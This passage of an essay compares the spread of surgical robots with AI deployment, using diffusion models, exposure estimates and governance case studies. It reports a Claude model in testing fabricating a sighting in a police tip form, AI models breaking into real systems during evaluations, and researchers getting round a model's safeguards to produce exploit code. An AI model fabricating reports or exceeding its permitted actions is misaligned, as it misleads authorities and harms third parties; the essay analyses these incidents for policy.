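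AI models also spread much faster. After its clearance for prostate surgery, the robot took five to seven years to reach half its eventual US share. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI said it was rolling out a version of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to four types of ChatGPT subscriber, according to MacRumors. Unlike a hospital buying a robot, a customer doesn't have to raise $2 million or send anyone for training. In surgery, late adopters such as many German hospitals could learn from early ones, and researchers could compare the two. A product that reaches most of its users within days leaves fewer late adopters who can learn this way.

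Failures are also more likely to happen together when hospitals rely on the same model. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a given month. If the accidents are independent, about ten hospitals will have one each month, and there will almost never be more than 25. If all 1,000 rely on one model with a flaw that a single event can trigger, the average is still ten, but every hospital has an accident in one month out of 100 and none does in the other 99. A year without accidents would then be weak evidence of safety, since there is an 89% chance of it even with the flaw.

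Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer seems to have had the same defect in many hospitals at once, but the deaths came one by one over years. Copies of an AI model can also affect each other. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that tests of a single AI agent can't always predict how a group of them will behave.

Researchers also have less time to study a model before another replaces it. GPT-5.6 Sol was in the news in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and GPT-6.2 Sol was reaching ChatGPT's subscribers in November. A two-month trial that started on the day Astra came out would have ended in early November, leaving about three weeks to analyse the results before GPT-6.2 Sol arrived. Surgeons have the same complaint about new versions of surgical robots, but over years rather than months. Old results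 would still be useful if each model were at least as safe as the last, but GPT-6.1 Astra shows that developers can't assume this.

The last difference favours AI, because a developer can almost immediately withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. OpenAI did so with its long-running model, and could then return to an earlier one. A hospital that stops using a robot has still paid for it, and its younger surgeons may never have learned the open operation. Withdrawal doesn't work for a model that anyone can download or that somebody has stolen. It may also be difficult once businesses depend on the model. Somebody has to notice the harm first, which took about a decade with keyhole surgery for cervical cancer.

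## Forecasting when deployment will outrun evidence

Hospitals and AI developers have both put technologies into wide use before finding out how those technologies affect people. The most useful quantity for forecasting where this will happen next is the number of people exposed to a technology before adequate outcome evidence exists.

Suppose N(t) people a year have a certain kind of operation, and surgeons use a new technology on a share s(t) of them. The number exposed is then:

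E = ∫ N(t) × s(t) dt, from t = L to t = T

L is the launch date and T is the date of the first adequate evidence. The integral adds up the patients from each year. The yearly counts in Marcus and colleagues, for instance, add up to 11,644 robot-assisted prostatectomies in English NHS hospitals from April 2006 to March 2015. The first randomised trial comparing the robotic operation with open surgery came out sixteen months later, when the total was probably around 17,000.

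The share of operations done with a robot can mislead on its own. In 2014–15, English surgeons used robots for a far larger share of partial kidney removals than of abdominal hysterectomies, but the numbers of patients were similar (437 and 368) because hysterectomy is much more common.

E measures how many people take a risk whose size nobody knows yet, not how many are harmed. Judging by the trial, most of those 17,000 men probably fared no worse with the robot than they would have without it.

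A forecaster has to say in advance what evidence would be adequate, including which outcome it must measure and what alternative it must compare against. Otherwise an enthusiast can date T from the first favourable case series, and a sceptic can always ask for a longer trial.

### Diffusion curves

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

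s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, the share at which use levels off. The midpoint, m, is when use reaches half of K. The growth rate, r, sets how steep the curve is. While use is rare, it multiplies by e^r each year, so at r = 0.8 it slightly more than doubles. At the midpoint, the share rises by rK/4 a year, which is 20 percentage points if r is 0.8 and K is 100%.

The logistic curve gives a convenient shortcut. If N is constant and the evidence arrives well after the midpoint, then:

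E ≈ N × K × (T − m)

This works because about as many patients get the new operation before the midpoint as still get the old one after it. T − m is the evidence lag, so exposure is about the lag multiplied by the number of patients per year once use has levelled off.

The logistic curve doesn't explain why anyone adopts. A model that the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969 tries to. If F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then:

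dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The last factor, 1 − F, is the fraction that has not yet adopted. Each year, some of this group adopt for reasons unrelated to other adopters, such as advertising, at a rate p. Others adopt because of those who already have, at a rate that grows with F and depends on q. If p is close to zero, adoption nearly follows a logistic curve with growth rate q.

Half of the eventual adopters have adopted after ln(2 + q/p)/(p + q) years. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.01, that is about five and a half years. Raising p to 0.1 cuts it to about two and a half. A developer that adds AI to software its customers already own may raise p, because customers don't have to wait for a neighbour to show that it works.

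In practice, p and q are hard to estimate separately, for the same reason that it was hard to tell whether neighbouring hospitals bought robots because of each other. The Bass model also describes only who has a technology, and an owner may rarely use it.

### Cervical cancer as a test

A forecaster at the end of 2010 might have wanted to know how many American women would have keyhole surgery for cervical cancer before a trial measured survival. Keyhole surgery's share of radical hysterectomies had risen from 1.8% in 2006 to 31.1% in 2010, according to published figures that Melamed and colleagues cite.

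If the ceiling is 100%, the log odds of the share, ln(s/(1 − s)), rise by r each year. They rose from −4.00 in 2006 to −0.80 in 2010, or 3.20 in four years, so r is 0.80. At that rate, they would reach zero, a share of 50%, in 2011. Melamed and colleagues' own counts, from a national cancer database, show the actual share after 2010.

| Year | Logistic forecast | Cancer database |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 31% (used for the fit) | 34% |
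| 2011 | 50% | 51% |
| 2012 | 69% | 57% |
| 2013 | 83% | 58% |

The forecast was almost exactly right about the year in which keyhole surgery would reach half of operations, but it then overshot because the ceiling was much lower than 100%. The two series come from different sources, and the database figures cover only women with certain early stages of the disease at accredited hospitals. But the two series differ by only three percentage points in 2010, so the change of source can't explain a miss of 25 points in 2013.

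The miss affects the exposure estimate less than it might seem. Ramirez estimates that American surgeons do about 1,600 radical hysterectomies a year. The yearly shares are averages, so the fitted midpoint falls in the middle of 2011, about 6.7 years before the LACC trial's first results came out in March 2018. The shortcut multiplies the two figures, which gives nearly 11,000 women.

With a ceiling of 75%, close to the highest share in later data, the same two starting figures put the midpoint in late 2010, more than seven years before LACC reported, and the exposure at about 8,800 women. Adding up the recorded shares, with rough guesses for the missing years, gives about 8,000. If these women ran the extra risk of death that Melamed and colleagues estimated, about 300 more of them died within four years than would have after open surgery. The uncertainty in their estimate gives a range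 of 100 to 500.

The forecaster could also have estimated T. At about 70 women a year, LACC would take until about 2017 just to enrol 600, and its main outcome took four and a half years to measure. Nobody could have known in 2010 that keyhole surgery was worse, but it was already fairly clear that thousands of women would have the operation before anyone found out.

### When the curve fails

The method worked best for English prostate surgery. A curve with a 100% ceiling, fitted to the robot's share of operations in 2006–07 and 2010–11, has a growth rate of 0.43 and predicts a share of 65% for 2014–15. Marcus and colleagues found that the actual share was 63%.

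The same method badly overestimates the robot's share of partial kidney removals. That share was 1.3% in 2008–09 and 16.4% in 2012–13, which gives a growth rate of 0.67 and a forecast of 43% for 2014–15. The actual share was 27%. The forecast was only two years ahead, and early growth had been faster than for prostate surgery.

Early adoption figures contain almost no information about the ceiling, the level at which use will eventually plateau. While use is rare, the logistic curve is nearly the same as K × e^(r(t − m)), where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate, t the time and m the midpoint. A low ceiling with an early midpoint therefore fits about as well as a high ceiling with a late one. A forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as how many hospitals could afford the machine or how good the existing operation is. Without such evidence, it is better to give a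 range.

### Five things to check

Forecasters cannot fit an adoption curve for technologies that have no usage figures. For these, the surgical record suggests five things to check, some of which affect how quickly the technology spreads and others when the evidence arrives.

1. **Whether buyers gain by showing that they have it.** American hospitals did with robots. If the answer is no, that is only weak reassurance, because English prostate surgeons took up the robot about as fast with much less competition.
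2. **Whether clearance requires outcome evidence.** A regulator that requires it can bring T forward, even to before launch. The FDA required trials for robotic mastectomy but not for prostatectomy.
3. **How long the harm takes to appear.** This delay, d, sets a minimum for T. In the early years of a technology, use multiplies by e^(rd) while researchers wait for the first patients' results. For cervical cancer, with r at 0.8 and d at 4.5 years, that is a factor of about 37. For a sepsis alarm whose failures show up within a month, use grows by only about 7% in the meantime at the same growth rate.
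4. **Whether anyone can observe the harm.** Somebody has to connect a bad outcome with the technology and compare it with what would have happened otherwise. Not even a very busy hospital could have done this for cervical cancer. With AI, the public often can't see the outcome at all. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, list effects after release among the areas in which information is lacking.
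5. **Whether users can go back.** This doesn't change E, but it affects how many more people are exposed after the evidence arrives. After LACC, for instance, many American surgeons soon went back to open surgery, but others carried on with keyhole operations.

The third check is the easiest to quantify. If r × d is well below 1, researchers who are watching can catch a problem before use has grown much. If it is 3 or 4, most of the exposure will come from people who adopted while the early results still looked good.

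### An example: doctors who consult chatbots

A doctor who is unsure about a patient can now describe the case to a general-purpose chatbot and ask what to do. This is a good example for forecasting because we don't know the outcome yet.

| What to check | Likely answer | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Do buyers gain by showing that they have it? | Not much, since most patients wouldn't know | Moderately |
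| Does clearance require outcomes? | No, because a doctor may consult a general chatbot without any clearance | Very |
| How long does harm take to appear? | Hours for a wrong dose, years for a missed cancer | Very sure that it varies, unsure which kind is more common |
| Can anyone observe it? | Rarely, since the patient's record needn't mention the chatbot | Moderately |
| Can users go back? | Yes for now, but perhaps less easily for doctors who trained with it | Not very |

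Even the current level of AI use is uncertain. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very fast, cites a study from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University who expect AI to spread slowly, cite an American Medical Association survey in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. In that survey, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. The two studies asked different questions, but their results still leave a lot of room for disagreement about how much doctors were using chatbots.

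The association's March 2026 survey found that 35% of respondents used generative AI for direct patient care. If that meant the same as asking it for a second opinion, use would reach 50% between October 2026 and March 2027 if it kept growing at the rate seen since 2024. A projection based only on growth from 2023 to 2024 would have given a date of about 2044. Both projections are very uncertain.

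Fortunately, the growth rate may not matter most. The next table shows the expected years of use per 100 doctors after March 2026. In the first row, use stays at 35%. In the second, it follows a logistic curve towards 100% with a growth rate of 0.8.

| Growth in use | Outcome evidence in 2029 | Outcome evidence in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 350 |
| Logistic | 188 | 869 |

Exposure roughly doubles with rapid growth compared with no growth, and at least triples if the evidence arrives in 2036 instead of 2029. To estimate the number of patients affected, a forecaster would also need to know how many cases a week a doctor consults a chatbot about, which nobody seems to have measured well.

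It seems about 80% likely that more than half of American doctors will report using generative AI for patient care before a randomised trial shows how it affects patients' survival, complications or function. The trial could come first, because software is quick to test and a single large hospital group could run it. But the models would probably have changed by the time the results came out, so people could fairly argue about whether the evidence was adequate.

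The chatbots may well prevent more mistakes than they cause, in which case waiting for a trial would hurt patients.

### The trouble with choosing one case

Surgical robots are interesting largely because the evidence came so late. A forecaster who studies only cases like this will expect every technology to spread before evidence of its outcomes arrives.

The record on surgical robots includes some exceptions, such as bladder surgery and German prostate surgery, but these still come from a technology that someone chose as an example because its outcome evidence came late.

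*Unveiling the Chasm in Japanese robot-assisted surgery diffusion* (Natsume and Kano, 2026) provides a fairer sample, though only for the speed of adoption. It uses insurance claims to follow 21 major operations for which Japan had begun to cover robotic surgery by 2020, whether or not surgeons then took it up. In the year to March 2024, the robot's share of prostate removals was 91.9%. In four other common operations, including two types of hysterectomy, it was still below 16%, where classical diffusion theory puts the boundary between early adopters and the mainstream, although there is nothing special about that level in the data. Three more operations, on the lung and stomach, took six years to pass 16%.

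A forecaster who modeled all 21 operations on prostate surgery would have greatly overestimated robot use in at least those seven. Natsume and Kano suggest that cost is one reason for the lower use. A Japanese hospital needs to do an estimated 150 to 300 robotic operations a year to break even, and insurance generally pays no more for them than for ordinary keyhole surgery. Surgeons often switched to robots faster for rarer operations, perhaps because a few specialist hospitals do most of them.

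They also found that, within each specialty, operations that gained coverage in 2020 generally began with a higher share done by robot than those that gained it in 2018. In urology, surgeons used the robot for 31.9% of operations to repair a blocked kidney outlet in the first year of coverage, compared with 12.8% of bladder removals two years earlier. By 2020 hospitals already had the machines and trained staff, but the whole country was also more used to robots, so the comparison doesn't prove that experience within a specialty caused the difference. If it did, a new use for an AI system that a hospital already has may skip the slow early stage of adoption.

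Japan's figures measure how fast the robot spread, but not whether the evidence kept up. The best-known collection of cases in which people held back a technology is AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for technologies that somebody could have expected to gain a lot from but didn't pursue because the harms would mostly fall on others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) draws lessons from three of these cases.

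The first is geoengineering, deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost $1 billion to $10 billion, but climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. The second is nuclear power, which Italy banned and which American safety rules made about ten times as expensive to build. The third is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

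These cases show that people can resist a technology even when its potential gains are enormous, and that their resistance can delay evidence. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments. Challenge trials produce outcome evidence sooner, so refusing them made T later for the vaccines.

AI Impacts also points out that regulators get blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, which makes them cautious. This didn't make the FDA very cautious about robots, perhaps because people can blame a regulator only for harm they notice, and a reactor accident is much easier to notice than a late recurrence of cancer.

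AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has the opposite bias to the surgical case, because the researchers went looking for restraint. They found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing. They haven't investigated most of the cases on their longer list, which includes human genetic engineering and airships. They also doubt that everyone in the three main cases was tempted. For example, much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company can't charge for.

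Some technologies are adopted slowly even when the evidence comes first. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of self-driving cars, which they say people resist even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

We can't tell how often use outruns evidence by comparing a few late trials with a few resisted technologies, because nobody chose either group at random. Nor can the comparison show whether the five checks work, since they come from surgery, where the outcome was already known, and some technologies that fail all five may still have spread slowly. A better test would score every AI device the FDA authorised in one year on the five checks straight away, then see several years later which ones had spread before a trial. Until somebody does that, the checks are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for calculating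 a probability.

### Does safety slow AI down?

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the problem may be smaller for AI than the surgical case suggests. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) says that "AI diffusion in safety-critical areas is slow". They had reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They say a major reason is safety, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation it may face, and that regulators such as the FDA often enforce these limits on adoption.

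One example is Epic's sepsis model. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In effect, its predictions were based partly on the judgment of the doctors it was supposed to warn.

That illustrates well why complex models are hard to test, but it is a poor example of slow diffusion, because the model had spread widely before outsiders found the problem.

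The surgical robot is a harder test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the stakes were high and the FDA did supervise it. The robot took years to spread, which is slow compared with a chatbot, and they could reasonably count that as support. But the first prostate trial took even longer, and slow diffusion protects people only if evidence arrives faster than the technology spreads.

Safety concerns also slow adoption only when people think a technology is dangerous. With cervical cancer, surgeons thought keyhole surgery was the safer option.

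The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital may spend months in meetings before it buys a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The objection seems right about how predictive tools and chatbots spread, and it fits the slow adoption that Ali and colleagues found, since they studied only predictive tools.

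Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give millions of people access to a feature in a day, but diffusion depends on how often they use it and what for. They note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on a given day. They also say that many doctors use AI for low-risk work such as transcription, and that malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation discourage reckless uses.

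The point about intensity is good, and the exposure integral allows for it by counting uses instead of customers. The point about safeguards is less convincing, because surgeons faced all three safeguards when they adopted the robot. Most of them were doing what respected colleagues did and, for cervical cancer, what national guidelines allowed. That wasn't reckless, and a malpractice court is unlikely to punish it.

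The two camps are closer on the next few years than their titles suggest. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they agree that AI will spread fairly gradually until it can do virtually everything people can, and that industries will hand over tasks as they become convinced the systems are reliable enough. But industries can be convinced without any outcome evidence, and surgeons were convinced about robots before that evidence existed.

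Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge limits to their argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI starting to improve itself. They also never meant the diffusion argument to cover deliberate attacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the job market but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works.

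For attacks, then, a forecaster would need to estimate how many people an attack could reach and how soon an attacker could get the model, which may be the day it comes out. The curve of ordinary use is the wrong place to start, because one person with a capable model could take down a hospital's computers and affect every patient there, including those whose doctors have never used AI.

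## What could slow AI deployment where surgery's safeguards failed

The FDA cleared the da Vinci surgical robot because it resembled earlier devices, hospitals reported few of the injuries, and Medicare paid for the operations without asking for results. AI has a rough counterpart to each of these safeguards, and governments strengthened some of them in 2026. The US government can now get a model withdrawn within hours, which no regulator did to a surgical robot. But no government yet requires a developer to compare how people fare with and without a frontier model.

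### Approval before release

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, opens with a drug disaster from 1937. An American company tested a new liquid medicine only for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by making companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. It didn't require clinical trials of safety and effectiveness until 1962, after another disaster.

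The proposal borrows mostly from aviation. A developer would need a regulator's permission to start training a model with more than a set amount of computing. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to check each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would specify how the developer could deploy it and which safety measures had to continue afterwards.

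These experiments would test the model but not its effects on people, which isn't necessarily a flaw. Aviation regulators don't run randomised trials of new aircraft, yet American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the proposal's publication, at over ten million flights a year. (A collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025.) Testing the machine works for aircraft because engineers know fairly well which faults cause crashes. Surgeons wrongly thought they had similar knowledge about keyhole surgery for cervical cancer. For AI, *Certified Safe* lists writing adequate requirements and designing reliable experiments among the main unsolved problems.

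The American government chose a voluntary scheme instead, set out in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme as the basis for compulsory licensing.

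The order wouldn't cover a model that gave millions of people bad medical advice but was no good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that big developers could also decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The legal website Just Security argues that the president couldn't have made participation compulsory without using an existing law or getting a new one from Congress.

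### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain, gave the government another way to stop a release. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

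According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case it produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every other model it tested, including a much weaker one of its own, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable removed almost none of the danger the researchers had reported.

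Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government hasn't published its order. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also calls the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers began regaining access to both models the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

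OpenAI seems to have learned from its rival's experience. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or who has seen it. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank whose article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

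That seems right, at least for American companies that run their models on their own computers. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight is unlikely to refuse a request. But other developers can't learn much from a secret standard, and researchers can't check whether it predicts harm.

As passed in 2024, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to test their most capable general-purpose models, assess and reduce serious risks from them, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for most large developers.

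| Control | What it examines | Can it stop a release? | Does it test outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* proposal | The model, against agreed requirements | Yes | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | Not by itself | No |
| Export controls of June 2026 | One way round a model's safeguards | Yes, and did so after release | No |
| EU AI Act | The developer's tests and handling of serious risks | Not in advance, but the Commission can order a withdrawal | No, though developers must report serious incidents |

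Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, propose constraints on development and deployment that independent auditors can check. Auditors would make it harder for a developer to break its promises quietly, but they wouldn't necessarily find a harm that nobody had thought to look for. For example, a hospital could have passed a strict audit of its surgeons' training and still given women with cervical cancer the worse operation.

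### Finding harm after release

On 18 July 2026 a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On a page about the murder, it wrote in a form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

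The police found out when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

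The harm was slight, but the delay matters because the police couldn't have traced the tip to an AI model by themselves. Anthropic had the records and still took almost three months to find the tip and report it.

Anthropic had also been slow to find more serious incidents. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test records and found three break-ins, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the company found only in August because the first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

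A developer that keeps its records can search them later for a problem nobody knew about at the time, whereas no hospital could go back through 481 million operations this way. OpenAI's disclosure also prompted a competitor to look, which is a good reason to make developers share incidents.

But companies have to keep records long enough to investigate problems discovered later. Anthropic requires customers of Fable to let it keep their data for 30 days. If Anthropic then deletes the data, it couldn't investigate an event in a customer's account that was discovered after 81 days. The records also end with the conversation, so they wouldn't show that a patient who followed a chatbot's advice had a stroke the next month.

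Incident-reporting laws would probably not have covered the false tip. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines these mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, but it also centres on substantial damage. Both governments have reason to set a high threshold, since trivial reports could overwhelm officials. A lower threshold for incidents in which a model acts outside its instructions would give them earlier warning.

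Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events, partly because existing regulators could often act on the reports without new powers. Such a system would work better for sudden harms with an obvious cause, such as a break-in, than for slow harms that also happen without AI. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates the FDA's accountability for AI devices as strong, partly because of its adverse event database. The surgical robot's record suggests a lower rating, because the same kind of reporting seems to have missed serious complications, including some deaths.

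### Buyers, insurers and courts

A big buyer can demand evidence even where no law requires it. Medicare had that power over surgical robots and didn't use it. Governments are now large customers for AI, but they also want it quickly. The Congressional Research Service describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The memorandum also requires the systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable, though this doesn't guarantee good outcomes.

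Buyers can also pressure a supplier to loosen its conditions. The Center for American Progress describes how the Defense Department acted against Anthropic after the company tried to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified work. OpenAI signed its own contract the next day. Anthropic has since been fighting the department's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". A developer that insists on caution is in a weak bargaining position when the customer can go to a competitor.

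A single hospital is a tiny customer for an AI developer. Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people by the time it was withdrawn, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A hospital that asked for an outcome trial on its own would probably not get one. A national health service, or a large insurer that refused to pay for AI-assisted care without outcome data, would have a much better chance.

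Lawsuits could make developers more careful, but only if the people harmed can prove the cause. American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. In the cancer registry that Melamed and colleagues used, 9.1% of women died within four years of keyhole surgery for cervical cancer and 5.3% after open surgery. For a woman who died after keyhole surgery, the chance that she would otherwise have been alive at four years was therefore roughly:

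(9.1 − 5.3) / 9.1 ≈ 42%

That is below half, so every family could lose even if the operation had caused dozens of deaths. A product generally has to at least double a risk before statistics alone will satisfy this test. The final LACC trial results give about 60%, which would be enough, but the families couldn't have used them until the trial reported. Courts can't replace outcome evidence, because they need it too.

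The same arithmetic protects the maker of a chatbot that increases missed diagnoses by a third, but not a developer whose model breaks into a company's computers, because the records show who did it. A new European directive on product liability, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, also helps claimants by letting courts presume that the product caused the harm in some technically complex cases.

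Insurers could ask for outcome data before they cover a hospital or developer. But they learn about risks largely from claims, and harms that appear slowly produce few of them. Insurers may also prefer to exclude AI from their policies, since a flaw in one popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

### Conditional adoption of a chatbot in emergency departments

NICE introduced its three-year scheme for surgical robots after many hospitals had bought them. With AI, regulators and insurers have a chance to set conditions earlier, at least for new uses. Suppose a health service with 40 emergency departments wants to give its doctors a chatbot that offers a second opinion before they send a patient home. The figures that follow are invented but plausible.

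| Condition | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted scope | Second opinions on adults whom a doctor intends to send home; no prescribing, and the doctor decides |
| Staged rollout | Ten departments start at once, and ten more every four months, in an order drawn by lot |
| Outcome registry | Death or unplanned admission within 30 days, for every patient, with the version of the model and whether the doctor used it |
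| Stopping rule | An independent committee reviews the results before each new group starts, and halts the rollout if patients are doing clearly worse |
| Expiry date | Permission ends after two years unless the health service renews it on the basis of the results |

The random order turns an ordinary rollout into a trial. In the first year, the group of departments with the chatbot and the group still waiting for it each contribute 240 department-months of data. If each department sends home 2,500 patients a month, that makes 600,000 patients in each group.

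If 5% of patients normally die or need admission within 30 days, detecting a fall to 4.5% would take about 28,400 patients in each group by the standard formula. The trial needs more than that because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. Even if this raises the number tenfold, to 284,000 in each group, the health service has more than twice as many patients as the trial needs.

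Low use could invalidate the calculation. If doctors consult the chatbot about only a third of their patients, the rate among those patients would have to fall from 5% to 3.5% to bring the overall rate down to 4.5%, which is a lot to expect from a second opinion. The health service could train doctors to use the chatbot more, or accept that it can detect only a large benefit or harm.

The stopping rule also has to balance harm to patients against the risk of stopping a good tool by mistake. Suppose the committee halts the rollout when the chatbot group is worse by two standard errors, a measure of how much results vary by chance. At the first review, with 75,000 patients in the chatbot group and 225,000 in the other, the rule would require a difference of about 0.6 percentage points. A difference that size would mean about 440 patients had died or needed admission because of the chatbot.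 A more sensitive rule would limit the harm but stop more good tools, and even this one would stop a harmless chatbot up to 7% of the time over three reviews.

The first group is small for the same reason. By the time the second group started, 100,000 patients would have gone through departments using the chatbot, compared with 400,000 if every department had started at once.

The developer will probably replace the model during the year, so the trial should test a policy of giving doctors the current version rather than one fixed version. Before doctors received a new version, it would have to do at least as well as the old one on a set of past cases. The results would average over several versions, which is less precise but closer to what the health service wants to know.

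Thirty days is too short to reveal a missed cancer, so renewal should depend on linking the registry to cancer records for several more years. Because permission to use the tool expires unless it is renewed, the developer has a reason to help produce the evidence. An expiry date works only if the departments can still manage without the tool, which is easier after two years than after ten.

The wait would be the hardest condition to enforce. Many doctors already use generative AI for patient care, and one in a waiting department could open a chatbot on a phone. The trial would then compare doctors using an official chatbot with a group in which some use unofficial chatbots and others use none. The iROC bladder trial recruited well partly because patients couldn't get the new operation outside it. Regulators may no longer be able to limit general chatbots to trials in this way, but they still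 could for tools that need access to hospital records or act without a doctor.

### A rule that binds every developer

Suppose two developers have similar models ready. Each can release its model immediately or test it for three more months. The table shows their profits in billions of dollars, again with invented numbers.

| | B tests first | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 13 |
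| **A releases at once** | A 13, B 5 | A 9, B 9 |

Without a rule, the two developers face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two hospitals. Both release immediately and end up with 9 instead of the 10 they could have had if both had waited.

Now suppose a regulator fines developers that release early, and catches half of them. If A expects B to release early, A gains $4 billion by doing the same, so the fine has to exceed $8 billion. If A expects B to obey, A gains $3 billion by breaking the rule, so a fine of just over $6 billion is enough. The regulator can therefore deter early release with a smaller fine once developers believe their rivals will obey.

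The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, may be too small to deter developers from releasing a model early. For a developer with a turnover of $60 billion, it would be $1.8 billion. An order to withdraw the model would matter more, because it would take away the profit from the early release.

A rule that binds only A is bad for almost everyone, because A makes 5, B makes 13, and the public still gets an untested model. The June export controls were partly like this, since they removed Anthropic's new models while competitors kept selling models that could reproduce the reported exploit.

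The two-developer game also suggests why a company might ask for rules it wouldn't follow alone. After the controls ended, Anthropic called for strong rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for slower development. They may be sincere, but established companies can also gain from rules that newcomers find hard to meet.

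### What slowing would cost

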